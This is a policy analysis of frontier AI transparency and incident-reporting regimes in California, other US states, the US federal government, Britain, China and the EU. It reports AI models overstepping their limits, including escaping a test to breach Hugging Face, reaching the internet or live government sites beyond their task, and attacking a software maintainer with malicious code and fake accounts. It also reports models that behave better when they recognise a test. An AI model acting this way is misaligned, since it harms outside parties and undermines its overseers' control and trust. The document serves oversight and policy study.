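The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack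 or an act such as theft or murder.

Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish a few basic facts about each model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

### What developers publish

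A large developer's frontier AI framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards those thresholds trigger, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but the law requires it to follow them. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

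The second public document is a transparency report, due by the time the developer releases a model. Every frontier developer must list the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. Developers can put all of this in a system card. The law sets no minimum length for the summaries and doesn't require test scores.

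Even so, SB 53 guarantees the public more information about risk assessments than the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories publish summaries only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Developers that redact either document must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. They don't have to send that text to Cal OES, whereas signatories of the EU Code give the AI Office an unredacted framework. Redacted text may therefore reach neither Cal OES nor the public. SB 53 gives readers no procedure for challenging a developer's justification.

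### What Cal OES receives

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model, and it may use the model internally for months before that or never release it at all. The confidential summaries of risk from internal use are meant to cover this unreported use. Developers submit these summaries every three months by default, but may set another reasonable schedule in writing. Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries.

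According to a California Assembly committee analysis, late amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and substituted confidential summaries. Other amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to include logs, so an official would have little evidence for checking the developer's account.

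Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review reports from developers but is not required to review those from the public.

The exemption from the Public Records Act covers incident reports, assessments of internal use, and whistleblower reports from employees who work on these risks. The Legislature reasoned that releasing these documents might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep a weakness secret until the developer fixes it, but the exemption has no end date and still applies afterward.

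After considering the risks, Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports and employee reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out. The sharing clause doesn't mention the summaries of internal use.

From January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. It must combine the information and remove anything that identifies the companies. The report doesn't have to cover the risks of internal use.

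California might not receive every incident report directly. Cal OES may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and developers could then choose to follow it instead, even if it doesn't require them to report anything to California.

### The seven items under SB 53

| Item | The public | Cal OES, in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Nothing | Nothing |
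| Parameter count | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training compute | No figure | No figure |
| Training data | Nothing | Nothing |
| Evaluation results | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results, at release | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments for internal use |
| Safeguards | The general approach, in the framework, and the steps taken for each model | Only what a summary or incident report happens to include |
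| Incidents | How the developer identifies and responds to them | Reports of critical safety incidents |

SB 53 does not require developers to tell regulators or the public about a model's architecture, parameter count or training data, although AB 2013 requires a public summary of the training data. On these items, California therefore provides no support for the claim that disclosure to regulators can substitute for disclosure to the public, because the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives no information about them to check.

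The only thing the public can learn about training compute is that a company covered by the law has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning. The public can't learn whether the company used twice that amount or fifty times. The law relies on companies to determine whether they have crossed this threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definition of covered companies every year and consider whether outsiders could verify which companies meet it.

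The public receives more information about evaluation results and safeguards than Cal OES does. The reverse is true in the EU, where the AI Office, unlike the public, can demand a detailed technical file.

### The Midas Project's allegations

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, used the published documents to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. It alleged that OpenAI had violated its own safety framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. Its framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had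 put them in place.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, relying instead on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

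Critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project doubted the evidence because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

The second allegation, in September, needed less interpretation. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law, promising to assess each new model in four categories (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that The Midas Project found none of these tiers in the system cards of the GPT-5.6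 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The group alleged at least three violations.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it complies. It said that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, because OpenAI published assessments of Astra in those areas, but it is weak for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk.

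OpenAI may have assigned the missing tiers internally and left them out of the system cards, in which case the dispute is about whether it published the results that the law requires. If it never assigned them, it didn't follow its own framework. The system cards don't show which happened, but an official with access to OpenAI's internal records could find out.

Only the Attorney General can sue for violations. In February, the Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation, so the people who brought the complaint may not know whether anyone is pursuing it. If a court found three violations, the maximum fine would be $3 million, less than 1% of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer.

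The Midas Project did not need inside information or access to the models, because both the promise and the results were public. OpenAI and its critics could also argue about the evidence in public.

Nobody outside government could make the same comparison for internal use. The framework, which must explain how the developer will assess those risks, is public, but the summaries of the assessments go only to Cal OES. Its staff could compare the two, but the law requires Cal OES to review the incident reports but not the summaries. If a summary left out an assessment that the developer had promised in its framework, the omission could go unnoticed unless an official chose to look for it or an employee of the developer reported it.

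The Attorney General can sue over a summary that doesn't comply with the law, but SB 53 sets out no procedure for Cal OES to share summaries with the Attorney General. The Midas Project couldn't obtain one through a records request either.

### The Hugging Face incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and loss of control is one of its three kinds of catastrophic risk. But when two OpenAI models escaped from a test and entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, state officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

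| Critical safety incident | Why the July incident did not clearly fit |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, resulting in death or injury | It caused no death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The harm was far below 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but it caused no death or injury |
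| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | It happened during a test |

Only the fourth kind doesn't require harm. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The statute's exclusion is somewhat narrower. It covers only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, so a test with another purpose might not be excluded. Even then, the state would have to show that the models had used deception and that this revealed a greater catastrophic risk.

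Some exclusion for tests makes sense, because developers might test less if they had to report every alarming result. The difficulty comes when a model does more than it was asked to do in the test. KQED describes an earlier case in which a researcher challenged a version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did this, but it also found a way to reach the wider internet, which was not part of what the researcher wanted to test.

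SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the incident, so California depended on the company's decision to make it public. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, noted that the law didn't cover those incidents either.

OpenAI, a California company, sent the EU's AI Office a confidential report that California's own regulator had no right to demand.

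But lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to notify the EU of the July incident. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says the July incident was arguably none of these. The European Commission's guidance also includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

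Confidential reporting also left outsiders unable to judge the EU's response, since they may not be able to tell whether an agency has received a report. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in late July the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with "silence".

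OpenAI's voluntary disclosures gave other developers more to learn from than either law did. Fischer and Presta note that the company published a technical report on the incident and allowed a third-party investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, says such investigations produced concrete lessons about building safer systems, although their limited scope left important questions open.

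Companies have been less forthcoming about other incidents. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, but waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised for waiting until its own investigation was complete. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

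Fischer and Presta found that no such breakout has clearly met SB 53's definition. Cal OES's first annual report could therefore contain very few incidents, or none, even though developers disclosed many during the year. A low total would mostly reflect the definition, but readers who saw only that total might take it as good news.

### Proposals to widen the definition

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, and the state have both proposed changes since July. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defines such an incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

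That definition would cover the Hugging Face incident but exclude some others. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website when it should have used a practice form. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), nobody processed the applications and the department said its systems were never compromised. The model had gone beyond its task without breaching anyone's security, so OpenAI's wording would probably not require a report. It would also not cover Mythos 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, unless the files belonged to a third party.

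Federal agencies published a broader definition the same month, in voluntary guidance on training and testing AI agents. It covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set, whether or not they affect anyone outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident but didn't become one. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting also cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

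Even under a broader definition, a developer could report an incident on time months after it happened, because SB 53's 15 days run from discovery. In another of Anthropic's cases, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor models would help with late discovery, depending on how thorough the monitoring had to be.

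An incident report also may not be enough to establish later what happened. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws don't specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence the developer must keep. GovAI wants lawmakers to specify which data developers must preserve and to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents.

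In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). He asked them to consider adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition, including those that developers had recently disclosed. He also asked whether independent organisations should verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that SB 53 requires. Newsom's spokesperson Tara Gallegos told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

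*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards, expand incident reporting and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. For now, the 2025 definition still applies.

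If California widens the definition of a reportable incident but keeps the Public Records Act exemption, Cal OES will learn about many more incidents while the public sees only anonymous totals. Other developers won't be able to read the reports either, even though they may be about to make the same mistakes. GovAI recommends requiring companies to share lessons from incidents across the industry.

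Confidentiality may not make the reports much more candid. Hoefer observes that a useful report can explain exactly what failed, what the engineers knew and when, which would help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. SB 53 lets the Attorney General, who can sue the developer, see the reports. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give developers some legal protection if they report early and candidly.

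### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied much of California's approach. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes SB 315 as modelled on the California and New York laws. LaRoche notes that all three laws make the largest developers publish a safety framework but send incident reports to state authorities.

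New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, but Fischer and Presta found that both states define an incident essentially as California does, so agencies in all three states will have the right to the same few reports. An incident like the one in July would probably not reach officials in New York or Illinois either.

Illinois adds an annual independent audit of large developers, a requirement that advocates had failed to get into the other two laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. An auditor with access to the company could answer questions that the Midas Project couldn't, such as whether OpenAI had assigned its risk tiers. How much the public would learn depends on how much of the audit it can read.

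*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the Washington think tank AEI, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is strongest for the public part of these laws. A confidential report helps only if the agency that receives it can act on it, while a published framework lets critics object to a weak threshold without waiting for legislators to write a better one.

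### The Carnegie report

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as having two parts. The state trusts developers, who have much of the technical expertise, to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence. Government bodies then verify what the companies claim. The law aims to gather evidence for later policy, since rules written too early may fail, but waiting too long may leave people unprotected.

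The guide identifies several choices California still has to make, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should prioritize incident reports. It also concludes that the state must ensure government receives enough information about serious incidents.

SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Cal OES can read what developers send it, but unlike the AI Office, the law does not let it demand more documents or access to a model. The Attorney General can investigate and sue, but first needs a reason to suspect a violation. In 2026, the Midas Project twice provided such a reason, using public documents.

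## Confidential government review in the United States, Britain and China

Cal OES works only from what developers write to it. In the United States and Britain, government bodies also test frontier models themselves, sometimes before release, and in China most providers need the state's acceptance before they offer a model to the public. The officials who do this work largely decide for themselves what to publish about it, and they can keep three different things secret:

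- A confidential file is information about a model, such as its answers in a test, that officials hold but don't publish.
- A confidential finding is a conclusion that officials reach about a model but don't publish.
- A confidential rule is a standard that officials apply but don't publish.

Suppose a government ran the SHP2 protein test, in which OpenAI's Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. The file would be the laboratory data and Astra's predictions, the finding would be that Astra fell below the threshold, and the rule would be the threshold itself. If only the file were secret, a biologist could still argue that 0.60 is too high. If the government published the finding but not the rule, people would learn that Astra was below the danger level but not what that level was. If it published neither, they might not know that anyone had run the test.

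| Country | File | Finding | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Confidential | Mostly confidential since June 2026 | Confidential |
| Britain | Confidential | Public when the testing institute chooses | No legal standard for release |
| China | Confidential | Public only if the service is accepted | Mostly public |

### The 2023 order and its repeal

President Biden created the first federal reporting duty for frontier models in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. SB 53 later adopted the 10^26 threshold. Developers had to tell the Department of Commerce about their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests.

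The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence and restricts what officials may publish from companies' reports. The reports were therefore confidential, but anyone could read the threshold and the list of what developers had to report, and object to either.

In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed making the reports quarterly but never finalised the proposal. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary.

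### The June 2026 order

Trump returned to the subject after models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", those whose cyber abilities exceed a certain threshold. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early.

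The access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to those partners, so the government may have a model well before ordinary customers do. The order provides only for access and doesn't mention architecture, parameter count, training compute or training data. Officials can produce their own evaluation results, but the order gives them no right to a technical file like the one in the EU.

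The order classifies the process for measuring cyber abilities. The threshold is also classified, and officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it, so the same official sets and applies the standard, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this secrecy with the EU's public criteria. Because the EU publishes its threshold of 10^25 operations, critics can argue that compute is a poor measure of danger. Critics of the American threshold can't assess it this way because they don't know what it is.

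Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Publishing the questions in a cyber test could reveal which flaws the NSA knows about, and developers could train their models on the questions. Neither reason applies to the framework's procedures, such as the rules on who may ask for a model and what happens if officials object to its release.

The White House nevertheless decided not to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, excludes open models, and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art".

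Even the companies involved may not have a copy of the Trump AI framework. They saw a draft and sent back changes, but by September they were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Axios also reported that the framework has no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents that a model causes before its release, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

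### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it could not provide Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to foreign persons, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He used export controls, the laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. It suspended access for all customers because complying would have been difficult, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The models came back on 1 July, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

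RUSI, a British defence think tank, attributes the directive partly to a disagreement over a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the warning apparently came from Amazon and argues that the decision followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold.

Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although the June order expressly says it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence. The America First Policy Institute sees the order as standardising what developers already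 did through programmes such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives defenders early access to models.

The order resembles the industry's earlier practice, and participation is voluntary. But developers had just seen Anthropic lose access to its own customers for almost three weeks, which gave them good reason to agree to a request from the same government. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) noted in July that the procedures, standards and definitions were still unpublished, so a developer could not easily predict the consequences of refusing.

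Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, since the government may have had good evidence that the jailbreak was dangerous. But the government was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Transformer could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. A published threshold and a short account of the evidence would have helped outsiders judge.

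Groups on both the left and the right oppose the secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that it violates the rule of law. The signatories of ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, and the free-market R Street Institute.

### The exemption for commercial secrets

Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request federal records, and an agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential and that the government obtained from a person, a term that includes companies.

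For decades, courts usually asked whether publishing information that a company had been required to submit would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much each grocery store received from the food stamp programme. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

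The newer test favours frontier developers. OpenAI has kept its parameter counts private since GPT-4, so a count it gave to an agency under a promise of secrecy would probably meet the test, even if the number was of little use to a competitor. A 2016 amendment also requires agencies to foresee some harm from disclosure before withholding information, but judges disagree about how much this adds for commercial information. Unlike the EU's rules on access to documents, Exemption 4 has no exception for an overriding public interest.

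Exemption 4 covers only information "obtained from a person", however. An agency's own conclusion about a model doesn't come from the developer, so the agency can withhold it under Exemption 4 only to the extent that it would reveal information the developer supplied. The exemption is even less likely to cover a threshold that the government wrote itself. Exemption 4 therefore protects the developer's file much better than the agency's conclusions or thresholds, and an agency that wants to keep those secret usually needs another exemption.

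### The lawsuit over the framework

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also asked for a Vaughn index, a list of any withheld records with the reasons for withholding each one. On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued the White House cyber office and three other bodies, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

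After Protect Democracy sued, the government released 132 pages on its AI evaluation framework within about two weeks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who received a copy, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). People who request records often wait much longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports a record backlog of requests and an average wait of 171 days for a simple request to the Department of Education.

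The two sides agreed in September on what the government would produce, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the cyber office withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index.

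| Records | Pages | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security information, and Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 5 protects legal advice and internal deliberation. The government applied the exemption for commercial secrets only to the names of the trusted partners, which it said came from developers' confidential customer lists.

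The government keeps the framework itself secret for its own reasons. Axios observed in August that the June order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. Protect Democracy can also point to *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), in which the Supreme Court held that agencies can't treat a policy they have adopted as internal deliberation. That ruling wouldn't defeat a valid national security claim, and judges tend to defer to the executive on such claims. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed.

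Protect Democracy had also asked for records of the legal authority behind the framework. In response, the government identified a draft order from nine days before Trump signed the final one, but withheld it. If the framework has a legal basis beyond the published order, the government has not made it public.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Most of the US government's published findings on frontier models have come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have let it test models before release, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

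CAISI mainly receives access to models, and the agreements let it test them in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May, including some of unreleased models. CAISI has published some of its results, including joint tests with its British counterpart on versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in 2025.

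In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House.

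CAISI still publishes some material on methods. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark meant to help agencies judge a model's risks, through a partnership with the center (FedScoop, 2026, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). On 24 November the center, apparently under the new abbreviation CAISSI, asked for public comment on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model. Chemists and biologists can therefore criticise how the government thinks such tests should work, but they can't see how a particular model performed.

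In the spring, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, favored the voluntary arrangement over a regulatory choke point, which it said would "inevitably become a tool of political power". It argued that sharing models with CAISI a few weeks before release would need no new law. OpenAI has proposed making CAISI the government's main body for evaluating frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). But under the June order, the decision on which models are covered belongs to the NSA, an intelligence agency that traditionally publishes much less of its work than NIST.

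### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a research body within the British government's technology department. It has no legal power to demand a model or delay a release, and tests models by agreement with their developers. Because it doesn't license models, it has no pass mark to keep confidential. It publishes some of its tests and software, including Inspect, which anyone can download and use to run evaluations.

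The institute keeps developers' information confidential but can publish its own findings, even embarrassing ones. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reported that during one of the institute's tests in July, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left the model's internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. It found no evidence of resulting harm.

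Its staff then replayed the scenario with changes. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they remarked more often that they were in a test, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use. In its own assessment, published the same month, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

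Because the finding was public, readers could compare the two accounts and question the test conditions. The attack had reached people outside the institute, so keeping it secret might have been difficult. The report is better evidence that the institute will publish its own mistakes than that it will publish an awkward result about a developer whose cooperation it needs.

Anthropic decided not to give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, and the institute could not legally require it to, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand access to a model. Conner also asks whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a rule that the British public can't read could limit which models the institute tests.

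Governments can also share confidential findings with each other. Thurnherr (2025) proposed that the British and American institutes share some categories of information with similar institutes abroad, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case. Sharing lets more experts read a finding and may expose mistakes, but it doesn't let scientists outside government respond.

### China's filing system

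China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, but not to models that a company only develops or uses internally. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most chatbots.

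The provider carries out the assessment itself or hires another organisation to do so. The provider then submits the report along with its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials can also ask about the source, size and type of the training data and how the algorithm works. Article 19 of the Measures requires them to keep trade secrets confidential.

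Much of the standard is public. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, and that has since become the basis of a national standard, lists 31 risks. They range from inciting subversion of state power to discrimination and infringement of intellectual property. It also sets numerical thresholds:

- Reviewers must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
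- The model must answer at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer.

The public can therefore see that a model may give up to 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. A critic could call this too lenient, or object that the risks covered mostly concern political control and content, with little on catastrophic misuse.

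Developers in China could read the written standard but still not know exactly what officials were testing. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials also put their own questions to models, many of them on politically sensitive subjects. An employee of one Chinese AI company told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the company had to ask its peers and guess what to change.

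The Cyberspace Administration publishes a register of the services it has accepted, which had 302 entries by the end of 2024 and has grown since. Each entry gives the model's name, the company that filed it, the province or city, and the date. It doesn't include the security assessment, the test scores or any of the seven items. Some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, voluntarily publish their model weights, so anyone can count the parameters.

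Customers can use the register to confirm that a chatbot has passed the assessment. The US government gives American customers no such confirmation about GPT-5.6. Because the register lists only successes, a missing model's provider may have failed the assessment, may still be waiting for an answer, or may never have filed.

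## Whether regulators can check what they receive

A regulator that receives a complete file may lack the competence to find the errors in it, or the independence to report the errors it finds. The EU's AI Office provides the best test of both, because EU law lets it examine a model itself as well as the documents about it.

### Access under Article 92

The EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model on two grounds. It may do so if a developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks to the EU, for example after a warning from the scientific panel. In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. A request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

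The details are in Articles 2 to 4 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The table lists the kinds of access that Article 2 mentions and gives an example of what an official could do with each.

| Access | Example of its use |
|---|---|
| An API, the connection through which software sends requests to a model | Repeating a benchmark |
| Internal access | Testing a version that the developer has not released |
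| Source code | Finding out how filters treat a dangerous request |
| Model weights | Counting the parameters, or training the model further to see what else it can do |
| The infrastructure that hosts the model | Examining the security around the weights |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state while it runs | Testing whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test |

Access may include everything the developer's own employees have, and the wording does not rule out more. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed, and the developer may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what officials do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. With those logs, the developer could read the test questions and train its next model on them.

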